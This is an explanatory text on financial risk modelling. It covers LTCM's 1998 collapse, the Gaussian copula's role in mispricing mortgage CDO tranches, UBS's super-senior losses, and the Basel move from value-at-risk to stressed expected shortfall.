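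At the end of 1997, Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) returned about $2.7 billion to its investors. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999) reports that this reduced the fund's capital by 36%, to $4.8 billion, but that LTCM apparently kept its positions as large as before. Its assets of about $125 billion gave it a leverage ratio above 25. Stulz explains that the partners did not want to run a business that earned 17% and hoped to get back to the returns of 1995 and 1996.

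MacKenzie points out that the five biggest investment banks had an average leverage of 27 at the end of 1998, about the same as LTCM's at the start of that year. This comparison makes LTCM look safer than it was. The President's Working Group thought it likely that the fund's exposure to certain market risks was several times that of a major dealer's trading portfolio. A bank also has other income and sources of cash.

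### One covariance matrix for two purposes

Jorion (2000) argues in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management* that LTCM was wrong to use the same covariance matrix to choose its positions and to measure their risk. A covariance matrix lists the variance of every asset and the covariance of every pair, and any matrix estimated from past data contains errors. An optimiser looks for the trades with the most profit for the least estimated risk, so it tends to choose those whose risk the matrix understates.

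An invented case with two trades shows the size of the effect. Each trade buys one bond and sells a similar one short. All four bonds have the same volatility σ, the trades are independent, and they have the same expected profit per dollar. The true correlation within each pair is 0.90, so the true volatility of each trade is

σ√(2(1 − 0.90)) = 0.45σ.

Suppose the calibration window gives a correlation of 0.975 for the first pair and 0.775 for the second. The estimated volatilities are then 0.22σ and 0.67σ, which are half and one and a half times the true figure, so they are right on average. To maximise profit for a given risk, the optimiser sizes each trade in proportion to its expected profit divided by its estimated variance, so it puts nine times as much money into the first trade as into the second. The table compares this allocation with an equal split when the fund sets its estimated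 risk at $45 million a day.

| Method | Share in first trade | Estimated daily sigma | True daily sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50% | $45 million | $40 million |
| Optimiser | 90% | $45 million | $86 million |

With an equal split, the two errors partly cancel and the fund slightly overstates its risk. When the optimiser sets the split from the same data, the true risk is almost twice the estimate.

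Ju and Pearson (1998), in *Using Value-at-Risk to Control Risk Taking*, measured this bias under three assumptions about a trader's motives and behaviour. Estimated VaR was too low under all three, in some circumstances by a very large amount. A trader who understands the errors can use them to take more risk than the limit permits, but trusting the matrix and optimising with it also biases the estimate.

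In LTCM's case the errors did not average out, because the recent past had been calm for most of its trades at once. Sungard's *Case Study* (2006) reports that the correlation between corporate bonds of different credit quality had recently been 0.90 to 0.95 and fell to 0.80 during the crisis. A fall from 0.95 to 0.80 doubles the volatility of a trade that is long one bond and short the other. The *Case Study* also cites Jorion as reporting that the correlation had been as low as 0.75 in 1992. Under the same risk limit, a fund that used 0.75 instead of 0.95 could have held a position less than half as large.

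Jorion also argues that the method led LTCM towards trades that resembled selling options. These trades looked like arbitrage in recent data but were bets against extreme events, like the positions that bank managers took to game VaR.

### From Russia's default to the rescue

By the end of July 1998 LTCM's capital had fallen to $4.1 billion. One market participant quoted by Sungard traced the trouble to the closure of Salomon Brothers' Treasury arbitrage desk earlier that year. Salomon had to sell many of the positions that LTCM also held, which reduced their value.

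On 17 August Russia devalued the rouble and declared a moratorium on part of its debt. LTCM had no major exposure to Russia, but Times Higher Education's *A $4.5bn hole in the hedge* reports that many banks and hedge funds did and sold positions in other markets to cover their losses. Investors then moved into safer assets. LTCM was short many of the bonds they wanted and owned less liquid ones, so it lost money in many markets at once. US banks had their cluster of VaR exceptions in the same period.

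LTCM had estimated that the dollar swap spread, the gap between the fixed rate on a swap and the yield on a similar government bond, was normally about 0.30 percentage points, with an annual standard deviation of 0.15 points. According to McGraw Hill, the ten-year spread reached almost 1 point in September, four to five times its level during the previous six years. On LTCM's estimates, that was more than four annual standard deviations above normal.

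The table shows how the fund's leverage rose as its capital shrank. The last two columns show what would have happened if LTCM had kept the $2.7 billion and made the same trades and losses. All the leverage figures assume assets of $125 billion, which is reasonable because Sungard reports that the portfolio had not shrunk much by 22 September.

| 1998 | Capital | Leverage | Capital with the $2.7 billion | Leverage with the $2.7 billion |
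|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | $4.8 billion | 26 | $7.5 billion | 17 |
| 31 July | $4.1 billion | 30 | $6.8 billion | 18 |
| 31 August | $2.3 billion | 54 | $5.0 billion | 25 |
| 22 September | $0.6 billion | 208 | $3.3 billion | 38 |

If LTCM had kept the money, it would have had more capital on 22 September than it had at the end of August. It might still have needed help, since lenders would have seen it lose more than half its capital, but it would have had more time.

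In September LTCM's positions were too large to sell quickly. Its broker, Bear Stearns, demanded more collateral, and other firms tried to value its trades at the prices they would fetch in a forced sale. On 23 September Goldman Sachs, the insurer AIG and the investor Warren Buffett offered to buy out the partners and put $4 billion into the fund, but the deal fell through. Fourteen of LTCM's creditors and trading partners, mostly banks and securities firms, then agreed to invest about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund.

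Fourteen firms supplied the money to rescue Long-Term Capital Management, after the Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks and encouraged an agreement. Feridun (2005), in *Value at Risk*, incorrectly describes the rescue as a bailout by the Federal Reserve.

### The August loss in the model's own sigmas

Feridun puts LTCM's daily volatility target at $45 million. The partners' account supports this figure. They told MacKenzie that their risk model estimated the fund's volatility at 14.5% a year, or $696 million on $4.8 billion of capital. Dividing by the square root of 252 trading days gives about $44 million a day.

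August had 21 trading days, so the sigma for the month was

$45 million × √21 = $206 million.

LTCM lost $1.8 billion in August 1998, a fall of 8.7 standard deviations, which would be extremely unlikely under a normal distribution. The fund lost $550 million on 21 August, or 12.2 standard deviations. *Value-at-Risk*, a dissenting account of VaR, records another $550 million loss on 21 September.

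Feridun also reports that LTCM had estimated that a 45% fall in one month would be a 10-sigma event. The fund lost 44% in August, so this estimate may be the source of the "10 sigma" remark that Taleb attributes to two of the partners. Michael Mussa, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, also called the market's moves "ten standard deviations out", according to The Independent.

Higher correlation among the trades explains only part of the 8.7-sigma loss in August. Suppose LTCM had 20 equal trades and assumed a correlation of 0.3 among them, the figure the partners say they used. If all the trades had become perfectly correlated, monthly sigma would have been 73% higher, at $356 million, and the loss would still have been 5 sigma. If each trade's volatility had also doubled, as happens when the correlation between its two sides falls from 0.95 to 0.80, the loss would have been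 2.5 sigma, which is very bad for a month but believable.

### Jorion, Stulz and the partners

Jorion blames LTCM's reliance on a short history and the concentration of its risks. The partners told MacKenzie that the correlations among their trades came from five years of data. In early 1998, five years of data went back only to early 1993, just missing the low bond correlation of 1992. The risks were concentrated because many of the trades, though in different countries and markets, would lose money if investors suddenly wanted safer or more liquid assets.

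The partners reply that they deliberately made their estimates more cautious than the data. The swap spread's standard deviation had been 0.12 points a year, and they used 0.15. The correlations among trades had been 0.1 or lower, and they used 0.3. As a result, the model's volatility of 14.5% was higher than the 11% the fund experienced. The partners had told investors to expect 20%.

This is good evidence against the popular story that the partners believed blindly in their models. But like the Basel multiplier, their safety margin scaled up an estimate based on data from a calm period. The margin raised the volatility estimate to about a third above the fund's actual volatility up to then. Even with the margin, the estimate would have had to be nearly three times as high to make the August loss a 3-sigma event.

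Stulz takes a different view of what the loss can prove. He imagines that at the start of 1998 LTCM had a 99% chance of earning 25% that year and a 1% chance of losing 70%. The expected return is

0.99 × 25% − 0.01 × 70% = 24.05%,

which most investors would gladly accept. If the 1% chance came up, risk management would have worked perfectly, because the partners would have known the risk and chosen to take it. If the true chance of the loss was 25%, the expected return was only 1.25% and the risk managers had made a disastrous mistake. Stulz argues that the loss itself cannot tell us which case was real, since it could have happened in either.

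He is right that one loss is not proof, but it is evidence. A 70% loss is 25 times as likely in the second case as in the first. Someone who gave the second case a 10% probability before the loss should give it 74% afterwards. Counting the four profitable years before 1998 lowers this to 48% if the risk was the same throughout, though the risk had probably risen with the fund's leverage.

His example is also much more cautious than LTCM's own estimates. Stulz notes that the fund told investors to expect a loss of more than 20% in only one year in 50. With a volatility of 14.5%, a normal distribution gives that frequency if the expected return is about 10%. Under that distribution, a loss of 70% would occur about once in 60 million years. The partners may privately have thought such a loss more likely, but their published figures are inconsistent with knowingly accepting a 1% risk of it.

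Stulz allows that LTCM could have mismeasured its correlations, and cites a partner who said that correlations the firm had thought extremely small suddenly became large. Jorion later moved closer to Stulz's general point, accepting in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (2009) that even flawless risk management does not rule out big losses, which can come from business decisions and bad luck.

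As well as using VaR, the partners ran stress tests for a stock-market crash, a default by Italy, a devaluation by China and the failure of European monetary union. They set aside cash in case lenders demanded more collateral, and bought what was in effect insurance against an Italian default. Feridun's criticism that LTCM did too little stress testing is therefore too simple. The tests covered many events but omitted the one the fund needed, in which everyone else holding the same trades sold at once.

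MacKenzie thinks investors who held the same positions as LTCM were a large part of the problem. LTCM's success had led banks and other hedge funds to copy its strategy, and in January 1998 a new fund raised $700 million in a month from investors whom LTCM had turned away. Their overlapping positions formed what he calls a "superportfolio". When some holders sold, prices moved against the rest and forced more sales, as in August 2007. He accepts that investors also fled to safe assets, but argues that the forced selling added to the effect of that flight and sometimes pushed prices in the opposite direction.

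Much of his evidence comes from the partners, who had an interest in blaming their imitators. However, traders with no connection to LTCM also told him that the trades had been widely copied, and Sungard names Salomon Brothers and Merrill Lynch among the firms with similar positions.

LTCM could not have learned from five years of prices how its imitators would behave in a panic, because many had only recently taken up the trades. But it knew that others were trying to copy it. It avoided using the same dealer for both sides of a trade so that nobody could work out its positions, and it had raised the correlations it assumed between those positions, partly because it expected arbitrageurs' trading to link them. Even without a record of the imitators all selling at once, LTCM could have estimated how much it would lose if they did.

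## The Gaussian copula and the mispricing of mortgage securities before 2008

LTCM's partners assumed that their trades were almost independent, and in the following decade banks and rating agencies made a similar assumption about loans. If borrowers default more or less independently, a large pool of risky loans contains a part that almost never loses money, and a bank can sell that part as a safe security. The Gaussian copula became the standard model for calculating how large the safe part was. The result depended on how likely defaults were and how often they happened together, but the available data on American subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) came almost entirely from years of rising house prices.

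### Cutting a pool of loans into tranches

To create a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), a bank sets up a separate company that buys a pool of loans or bonds and pays for them by selling tranches. Each tranche is a claim on the pool that bears losses only after the tranches below it are used up. The lowest, or equity, tranche takes the first losses and earns the most interest. Mezzanine tranches take losses next, and the super-senior tranche at the top takes them last.

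Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, give an example with two bonds, each of which has a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1. The bonds are pooled and split into two $1 tranches. The junior tranche loses its dollar if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche only if both do. If defaults are independent, the senior tranche has a 1% chance of default and the junior tranche 19%. If the bonds always default together, each tranche has the same 10% chance of default as the bonds. With three independent bonds and three tranches, the chances are 0.1%, 2.8% and 27.1%, so two-thirds of the money is in claims safer than the bonds.

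The chances for the two tranches add up to 20% in both cases. Tranching doesn't remove any risk from the pool, and the correlation determines only how the tranches share it.

Rating agencies, which grade debt by its risk of default, rated these tranches on the same scale as corporate bonds, from AAA down through BBB to "junk". Coval and his colleagues report that about 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. Many investment managers could buy little or nothing rated below BBB, so a tranche's rating largely determined who could buy it.

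### Li's model and the one-factor formula

A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution. David X. Li, who had taught actuarial science before becoming a bank modeller, took the idea from research on annuities for married couples. MacKenzie and Spears (2014) recount in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’* that insurers had treated the deaths of husband and wife as independent, although losing a spouse raises a person's own risk of dying. Actuaries used copulas to account for this "broken heart" effect.

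Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, treated a company's default like a death. Each company has a survival time, and F(t) is the probability that it defaults by time t. For two companies A and B, the normal or Gaussian copula gives

P(both default by time t) = N₂(N⁻¹(F_A(t)), N⁻¹(F_B(t)); ρ).

N⁻¹ converts a probability into a standard normal value, so 5% becomes −1.64. N₂ is the joint distribution of two standard normal variables with correlation ρ. To simulate a pool, a computer draws one correlated normal number for each company, turns it into a probability and looks up the matching default date on that company's curve.

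Li valued a contract that pays $1 if at least one of five companies defaults within two years. Its value was 58 cents assuming the companies default independently and 16 cents assuming they always default together.

The normal copula was not entirely new to finance. Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist, worked out a special case between 1987 and 1991, and J.P. Morgan used the same correlation structure in its CreditMetrics software in 1997. Those models covered a single period, while Li's also modeled the timing of defaults.

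The simplest version has one common factor. Each borrower has a score

X = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × ε,

where M is the state of the economy and ε is the borrower's own luck, both standard normal. The borrower defaults if X falls below N⁻¹(p), where p is the probability of default. Once M is known, defaults are independent, so in a very large pool the share of borrowers who default is

p(M) = N([N⁻¹(p) − √ρ × M] ÷ √(1 − ρ)).

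An economy so bad that only 1% of outcomes are worse corresponds to an M of −2.33. For a pool of loans that each have a 5% default probability, the formula then gives a default rate of N(−0.96), or about 17%, with a correlation of 0.1, and N(−0.22), or about 41%, with a correlation of 0.4. If lenders lose half of each defaulted loan, the pool loses about 8% in the first case and 21% in the second. A tranche that starts to lose money when pool losses reach 15% would therefore take losses only in the second case.

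The next table gives the probability that this tranche loses anything, which happens when more than 30% of borrowers default.

| Default probability | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.014% | 0.43% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 0.66% | 3.5% | 8.3% |

Doubling the default probability doubles the expected loss on the whole pool but makes a loss on the senior tranche 46 times as likely at a correlation of 0.1. If the correlation is also 0.4 instead of 0.1, the tranche's risk of loss is nearly 600 times the original estimate.

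### No tail dependence

The Gaussian copula also makes joint extremes rare. Suppose two borrowers' scores have a correlation of 0.4. If one score is in its worst 5%, the chance that the other is too is 19%. The chance falls to 9% for the worst 1% and to 3% for the worst 0.1%. For any correlation below 1, it approaches zero as the threshold becomes more extreme, which statisticians call a lack of tail dependence. With a copula based on Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the chance would level off at about 20%.

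This matters most for senior tranches, which lose money only when defaults are extreme. The t copula gives the tranche in the top left of the table a 1.8% chance of losing money instead of 0.014%, for the same default probability and correlation. A modeller could get 1.8% from the Gaussian copula by raising the correlation to about a third, but that would change the estimated risk of the other tranches too.

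Market prices gave traders evidence of a problem with the model. From 2003–04 they could buy and sell standard tranches on indices of corporate debt, and could use the model to find the correlation that matched each price. If the model were right, every tranche of the same pool would give the same correlation, but the most senior tranche always needed a higher one than the mezzanine tranches. A lack of tail dependence in the model would produce this "correlation skew", but so would investors' indifference to tiny returns. One trader told MacKenzie and Spears (*'A device for being able to book P&L'*, 2014) that nobody would read a whole prospectus and hire a lawyer to earn an extra 0.03% a year.

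### Inputs from years of rising house prices

Li recommended taking default probabilities from market prices rather than from past defaults. He argued that a trading desk's profit depends on current prices, and that rating agencies had reacted slowly to the Asian crisis. A corporate bond's spread is the extra yield investors demand over a safe rate. The spread divided by the share of the bond's value that investors expect to lose in a default is a rough default probability. For example, a spread of 3 percentage points and an expected loss of 50% give a probability of about 6% a year.

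Spreads usually overstate the risk of default somewhat, because investors also want compensation for bearing it. But spreads narrow when markets are calm. If the 3-point spread falls to 1.5 points, the estimated default probability halves, even if no company's finances have improved.

The rating agencies, whose models mattered most for mortgages, mainly used historical defaults, but securities backed by subprime mortgages dated only from the 1990s. MacKenzie and Spears note that house prices had risen almost continuously since then and that the records included only one fairly mild recession. When prices are rising, a borrower who can't pay can usually sell the house or refinance the loan. The low default counts were therefore little guide to how many borrowers would default when prices fell.

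The agencies had even less evidence on correlation, so they relied on judgement. When Standard & Poor's introduced its CDO model in 2001, it used a correlation of 0.3 for two securities backed by the same type of loan, such as subprime mortgages. It used the same figure for two companies in the same industry.

For mortgage securities, a correlation of 0.3 was almost certainly too low. A company can fail because of a fraud or a bad product that doesn't affect its competitors. But in a pool of several thousand mortgages, most of the bad luck of individual households averages out, so large losses on the pool's mezzanine tranche come mostly from the housing market, which also affects other pools.

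### Tranches made from other tranches

Banks divided mortgage debt into tranches twice to create mortgage CDOs. They first pooled mortgages into mortgage-backed securities with their own tranches, then pooled mezzanine tranches from many of these securities into a CDO and divided it into tranches too. Banks could also repackage tranches of corporate-debt CDOs this way. A CDO made from tranches of other CDOs is called a "CDO-squared".

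Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of default over five years. The mezzanine tranche of each pool, which covered losses between 6% and 12%, was rated BBB−, the lowest investment grade. They then combined the 40 mezzanine tranches into a CDO-squared, assumed defaults in different pools were unrelated, and divided it into tranches in the same way. Its mezzanine and senior tranches both earned AAA. The researchers warn that an error too small to change a bond's own rating can drastically change the rating of a CDO-squared.

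The one-factor formula shows how large the effect can be. In an example with 100 pools, borrowers have a default probability of 5% and a correlation of 0.1 within each pool. Each pool has a thin tranche that loses everything if more than 17% of its borrowers default, which has about a 1% chance of happening. A new security combines the 100 thin tranches, and its senior tranche loses money only if more than ten of them fail.

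| Assumption | Chance that a thin tranche fails | Chance that the senior tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pools, 5% default probability | 1% | 1 in 160 million |
| Unrelated pools, 10% default probability | 12% | 2 in 3 |
| One housing market behind all pools, 5% default probability | 1% | 1 in 100 |

In the last row, all 100 thin tranches fail together, so the second round of tranching gives the senior tranche no protection. Real mortgage pools were somewhere between unrelated and identical, since house prices differ between regions. But the first row shows how safe the senior tranche could look in a model that relied on default data from calm periods and treated the pools as unrelated.

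### How the AAA ratings held up

Fitch, one of the three main rating agencies, used a ten-year default probability of 0.19% for AAA corporate bonds in its CDO model. In 2007, according to Coval and colleagues, Moody's downgraded 14% of the tranches it had originally rated AAA in CDOs backed by mortgages and other asset-backed securities. Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 AAA tranches of such CDOs that year, and 27 were downgraded to junk.

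A downgrade isn't a default, and the 0.19% figure for AAA comes from a different agency and applies to corporate bonds. But in Fitch's model, even BB+, the best junk rating, had a ten-year default probability of 10.18%, more than 50 times the AAA figure. Ordinary bad luck could hardly explain so many downgrades of that size so soon.

Even an accurate default probability would not have been enough to value a senior tranche. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008) compare many of these securities to catastrophe bonds because they default only in severe economic conditions. A senior tranche therefore loses money when most other investments are also doing badly, whereas a company can fail in a good year. Rare-disaster models imply that investors should demand a higher return on the tranche than on a corporate bond with the same chance of default. Coval and his colleagues found that investors received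 a far lower return than alternatives with similar payoffs offered.

### The correlation crisis of May 2005

Two years before the mortgage losses, the Gaussian copula failed in the market for corporate CDOs. Investors had bought so many mezzanine tranches from banks that the banks were left with a large opposite position they didn't want. To reduce it, the banks sold hedge funds insurance on the mezzanine tranches of standard indices. The hedge funds paid for this by selling insurance on the equity tranches, which brought in more than the mezzanine insurance cost. They sized the two positions so that a general change in credit quality would have roughly equal and opposite effects on them.

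The hedge did not cover a change in correlation. In the pool with a 5% default probability, the chance that fewer than 2% of borrowers default is 17% at a correlation of 0.1 but 53% at 0.4. Anyone who has insured an equity tranche therefore gains when correlation rises and loses when it falls.

On 5 May 2005, Standard & Poor's cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford to junk. The economy was healthy, so traders treated the downgrades as bad news about particular companies, which mainly threatened equity tranches. Traders in this market told MacKenzie and Spears that one large hedge fund then closed its position by buying insurance on equity tranches. This raised the price of that insurance and caused losses for other funds with the same trade. They closed their positions too, as LTCM's imitators had done in 1998. On some days, the standard model could not match market prices at any correlation.

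Several hedge funds and some banks lost heavily, but none failed spectacularly, and few newspapers covered the episode. Most banks kept using the same model. In 2007 and 2008 the model failed in the same way more often, as insurance on the safest tranches became more expensive than the model could produce at any correlation. Modellers then kept the Gaussian copula in use by replacing their fixed assumption that lenders recover 40% of a defaulted debt with one in which recoveries fall in a bad economy.

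The 2005 crisis was a clear warning about crowded trades and the model's weakness under stress, but it was a poor guide to the mortgage crisis because correlation caused the losses in a different way. In 2005, the hedge funds lost money because the correlation implied by equity tranches fell. Holders of senior mortgage tranches later lost money because defaults were much more correlated than the ratings assumed.

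### UBS and the "VaR neutral" tranches

The Swiss bank UBS created mortgage CDOs and sold most of the tranches, but the super-senior ones paid so little interest that they were hard to sell. UBS kept those and bought another $20.8 billion from others, according to its shareholder report, quoted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*. By the summer of 2007 it held $50 billion in total. Because UBS could borrow cheaply, it earned a small profit on each dollar it held, but it needed a very large position to make the business worthwhile.

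The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) describes how the bank came to overlook these tranches. Its risk measures relied heavily on the AAA rating. Staff regarded the positions as "VaR neutral", meaning they added nothing to value-at-risk, and left them out of key internal risk reports. The positions also required very little regulatory capital. Most business lines had no limit on the face value of such holdings. A limit of that kind would have restricted the holdings without relying on an estimate of their risk.

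The hedges made the position look even smaller. Some of the insurance covered losses only up to 2% to 4% of a tranche's value, or $20 million to $40 million on a $1 billion tranche. UBS still counted these tranches as hedged and left them out of reports to senior managers. For other tranches, it relied on specialist bond insurers, without allowing for the risk that losses on the CDOs could also bankrupt the insurers.

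UBS also ran stress tests, but the Commission found that they used shocks based on historical statistics and that the bank had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. According to Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, both VaR and the stress tests used data from five years of "relatively positive growth". In May 2007, managers in the fixed-income business were still planning an expansion that would need much higher VaR limits.

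UBS's research analysts had warned about subprime loans but did not expect AAA securities to suffer. At a risk committee meeting about losses at another of the bank's investment businesses, internal auditors had also mentioned that the tranches protecting a senior tranche could erode quickly. The bank ordered a closer look at its positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

UBS recognised the size of its exposure only in August 2007, the quarter when VaR exceptions surged at large banks. By the end of the year it had written down $18.7 billion, according to FX Markets' *Carry trades added to UBS subprime woes*, and super-senior tranches accounted for about half of its losses. By mid-2008 total write-downs had reached $42.8 billion. About $21.7 billion of that came from super-senior tranches, equal to 43% of the $50 billion that had added nothing to the bank's VaR.

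### How much was the formula to blame?

In February 2009 *Wired* published "The Formula That Killed Wall Street" by the journalist Felix Salmon. He wrote that Li's formula would be remembered for its major role in the losses that crippled the financial system.

The location of the losses and the dates when rating agencies changed their models count against blaming Li himself. MacKenzie and Spears put the losses on mortgage CDOs at $34 billion for Citigroup, $33 billion for the insurer AIG, $26 billion for Merrill Lynch and $22 billion for UBS. These securities were often handled outside the derivatives departments, where specialists used full versions of Li's model and a loss of $1 billion was notable but not fatal. The rating agencies mostly used older single-period models. Standard & Poor's adopted Li's approach only in December 2005, and Fitch had not adopted it before the crisis.

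The older models had the same Gaussian correlation structure, however, so the formula can still be at fault even though Li is not. With low correlations, it made large AAA tranches look justified, and its lack of tail dependence made the problem worse. But the rating agencies chose the correlations and default probabilities themselves. Even with a t copula, they would have had no data on a national fall in house prices.

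Bankers did not simply believe the model. MacKenzie and Spears base their study on 114 interviews, 29 of them with modellers, many of whom were openly critical of it. The evidence from before the crisis is thin, because only eight of the interviews with modellers took place before then. Five of those eight gave a view of the model, and four were negative. One of the four critics said it was not a model at all but "an elaborate interpolation". These four can't have been speaking with hindsight about 2008, and they included people who had helped develop the model.

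Banks kept using the Gaussian copula partly because of how they paid traders. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year contract for 100 that the bank values at 95. If the bank can record the 5 as profit on the first day, it counts towards that year's bonus. If the bank has to spread the profit over ten years, the trader will probably have left before most of it arrives. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, auditors became stricter about first-day profits and wanted to see a standard model with inputs taken from market prices. One modeller described the standard model's main purpose as "a device for being able to book P&L", or profit and loss. Risk controllers also used the model to check whether trades were properly hedged, so a trader who hedged using a better model could appear to be taking reckless risks.

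This better explains why derivatives desks kept using the model than why UBS lost money. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for bonuses. They had trusted the ratings and the hedges, and kept buying in the second quarter of 2007. But incentives can influence honest people too. The CDO desk could record its small profits immediately, and nobody was paid to ask whether an AAA rating meant the same for a super-senior tranche as for a government bond.

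Goldman Sachs's experience supports the view that the inputs mattered more than the formula. Goldman took default probabilities and correlations for mortgage CDOs from market prices, while other banks and the rating agencies used historical defaults. MacKenzie and Spears suggest that this may help explain why Goldman began to leave the subprime market in late 2006. Lawsuits prevented them from interviewing the people involved, so this remains a hypothesis. Goldman's traders had also lost money ten days in a row, which gave them another reason for alarm.

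The rating process made the model's errors larger. Standard & Poor's let banks download its model, so they could check a CDO's rating before creating it. Some firms used optimisation software to find the highest-yielding pool that would still produce a large AAA tranche. Like LTCM's optimiser, this software tended to select assets whose risk the model understated. Demand for these assets also displaced the traditional buyers of mezzanine mortgage tranches, who had examined the underlying loans carefully. The historical default rates came from a market in which those buyers still checked the loans, so the rates became less reliable as banks used them to create more CDOs.

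## Expected shortfall and calibration to a period of stress

UBS lost billions on tranches that had added nothing to its VaR. After the crisis, the Basel Committee decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall in its capital rules and to make banks use data from a past crisis as well as recent data. Changing the data affects the result much more than changing the measure.

### What VaR leaves out

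At a confidence level α, such as 97.5%, expected shortfall is the average of the VaRs at all higher levels:

ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, for u from α to 1.

If losses have a continuous distribution, this equals the average loss on the days when the loss exceeds VaR(α).

The trader who sold insurance for $10,000 a day, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of paying out $20 million, had a 99% VaR that showed no loss. The position's expected shortfall at 97.5% was about $790,000, because it averages the worst 2.5% of outcomes, including the payout.

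Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, listed four properties that a risk measure should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". Doubling every position should double the risk. Adding cash should reduce the risk by the amount added, and a portfolio that never does worse than another should not count as riskier. VaR meets these three conditions but can violate the fourth, subadditivity, which requires the combined risk of two positions to be no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

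Two $1 million loans show the violation. Each has a 4% chance of default, independent of the other, and the lender recovers nothing from a default. Each loan alone has a 95% VaR of zero, because it loses money in fewer than 5% of cases. The chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so together they have a 95% VaR of $1 million.

| Position | 95% VaR | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
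| One loan of $1 million | 0 | $0.80 million |
| Two loans of $1 million to different borrowers | $1 million | $1.03 million |
| One loan of $2 million | 0 | $1.60 million |

A bank that used VaR to limit its lending could therefore lend $2 million to one borrower but not $1 million to each of two borrowers. Expected shortfall correctly ranks the two smaller loans as less risky.

For shares and currencies this defect rarely matters. If two independent positions have power-law tails with index a, their combined VaR at a very high confidence level is about 2^(1/a) times the VaR of one. With an index of 3 the multiple is 1.26, well below the 2 at which diversification would stop helping. Loans, bonds and sold options are more exposed because they usually lose nothing and occasionally lose a lot. Daníelsson and his co-authors note that banks and regulators clearly preferred VaR despite the defect,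 mainly because it needs less data and is easier to backtest.

### The measure and the window

The Basel Committee chose a level of 97.5% for expected shortfall. Under a normal distribution, expected shortfall at level α is sigma times the height of the standard normal curve at the α quantile, divided by 1 − α. At 97.5% this is 2.34 sigma, while the 99% VaR is 2.33 sigma, so a bank whose model assumes normal returns would see almost no change from switching measures.

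The next table shows both measures for the portfolio whose daily volatility was 0.6% in a calm year and 3% in a turbulent one. The t distributions have the same sigma as the normal curve.

| Distribution | 99% VaR, calm | 97.5% expected shortfall, calm | 97.5% expected shortfall, turbulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.40% | 1.40% | 7.0% |
| t, tail index 4 | 1.59% | 1.69% | 8.5% |
| t, tail index 3 | 1.57% | 1.75% | 8.7% |

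With a tail index of 3, changing the measure raises the figure by 11%, while changing the window multiplies it by five. The window also matters more than the measure for the insurance seller. A 250-day window has a 78% chance of containing no payout, and historical simulation then reports a steady gain of $10,000 a day, whichever measure the bank uses.

### Stressed VaR and the trading-book review

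In July 2009 the Committee added stressed VaR to the existing capital charge. To calculate it, a bank applies market data from a twelve-month period of severe stress, such as 2008, to its current positions. The bank then multiplies the stressed and ordinary VaR by at least three each and adds the results.

For the portfolio in the table, assuming normal returns, the charge in calm conditions is 3 × (1.4% + 7.0%), or about 25% of the portfolio's value, before scaling to ten days. If volatility rises to 3%, the charge rises to 42%. The bank needs two-thirds more capital in the crisis instead of five times as much, but the charge includes the same volatility twice.

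The Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), which the Basel Committee adopted in 2016 and revised in 2019, replaces the two VaRs with a single expected shortfall calibrated to a period of stress. The Committee's *Internal models approach* lets banks design their own models within minimum standards.

Those standards tell the bank to find the twelve months since at least 2007 in which its present portfolio would have done worst. Banks seldom have 2008 prices for everything they hold now, so they may do the search with a reduced set of risk factors (the prices, rates and volatilities that drive the portfolio's value). They then scale up the result:

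ES = ES(reduced set, stress period) × ES(all factors, now) ÷ ES(reduced set, now).

Suppose the reduced set gives $30 million for the stress period and $8 million for the past year, and the full set gives $10 million for the past year. The bank's expected shortfall is then 30 × 10/8, or $37.5 million. The reduced set must account for at least 75% of the full figure, and the ratio used to scale up the stress figure, here 10/8, can't go below 1.

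This formula brings back some calm data because its ratio comes from the past year. The bank therefore assumes that the factors it left out would grow in a crisis in the same proportion as the ones it kept. If an instrument adds nothing to measured risk in a calm year, it leaves the ratio at 1 and adds nothing to the stressed figure. The formula would not have captured the risk of UBS's super-senior tranches. The Committee dealt with that case separately by barring banks from using internal models for securitisations.

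The FRTB also addresses a problem from an earlier crisis, when LTCM could not sell its positions in ten days. The rules assign each risk factor a liquidity horizon, from 10 days for the shares of large companies to 120 days for some credit instruments. They scale expected shortfall by the square root of the horizon, so the 120-day figure is about 3.5 times the 10-day one. This scaling assumes that each day's loss is independent of the last, but forced selling produces runs of losses, so even the longer horizon may be too lenient when many banks want to sell.

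The rules also limit the benefit of diversification between broad classes of risk. A bank calculates expected shortfall for the whole portfolio and for each class separately, then averages the whole-portfolio figure with the sum of the class figures. The invented bank with $60 million of shares and $40 million of bonds has a one-day expected shortfall of $1.57 million with a correlation of 0.2 and $1.87 million with no allowance for diversification, so its charge would start from the average, $1.72 million.

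If a risk factor has too few observed prices, the bank has to take it out of the expected shortfall model and calculate a separate loss for it under a stress scenario. The usual test is at least 24 real prices spread over the past year, or at least 100 however they are spread. Missing data therefore raise the charge, whereas an ordinary VaR model tends to leave out a risk that has no price history. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks in Britain, set out the total charge in *Internal model approach* (2023) as the sum of the expected-shortfall requirement, a charge for default, the charge for these "non-modellable" factors and another for risks the model omits.

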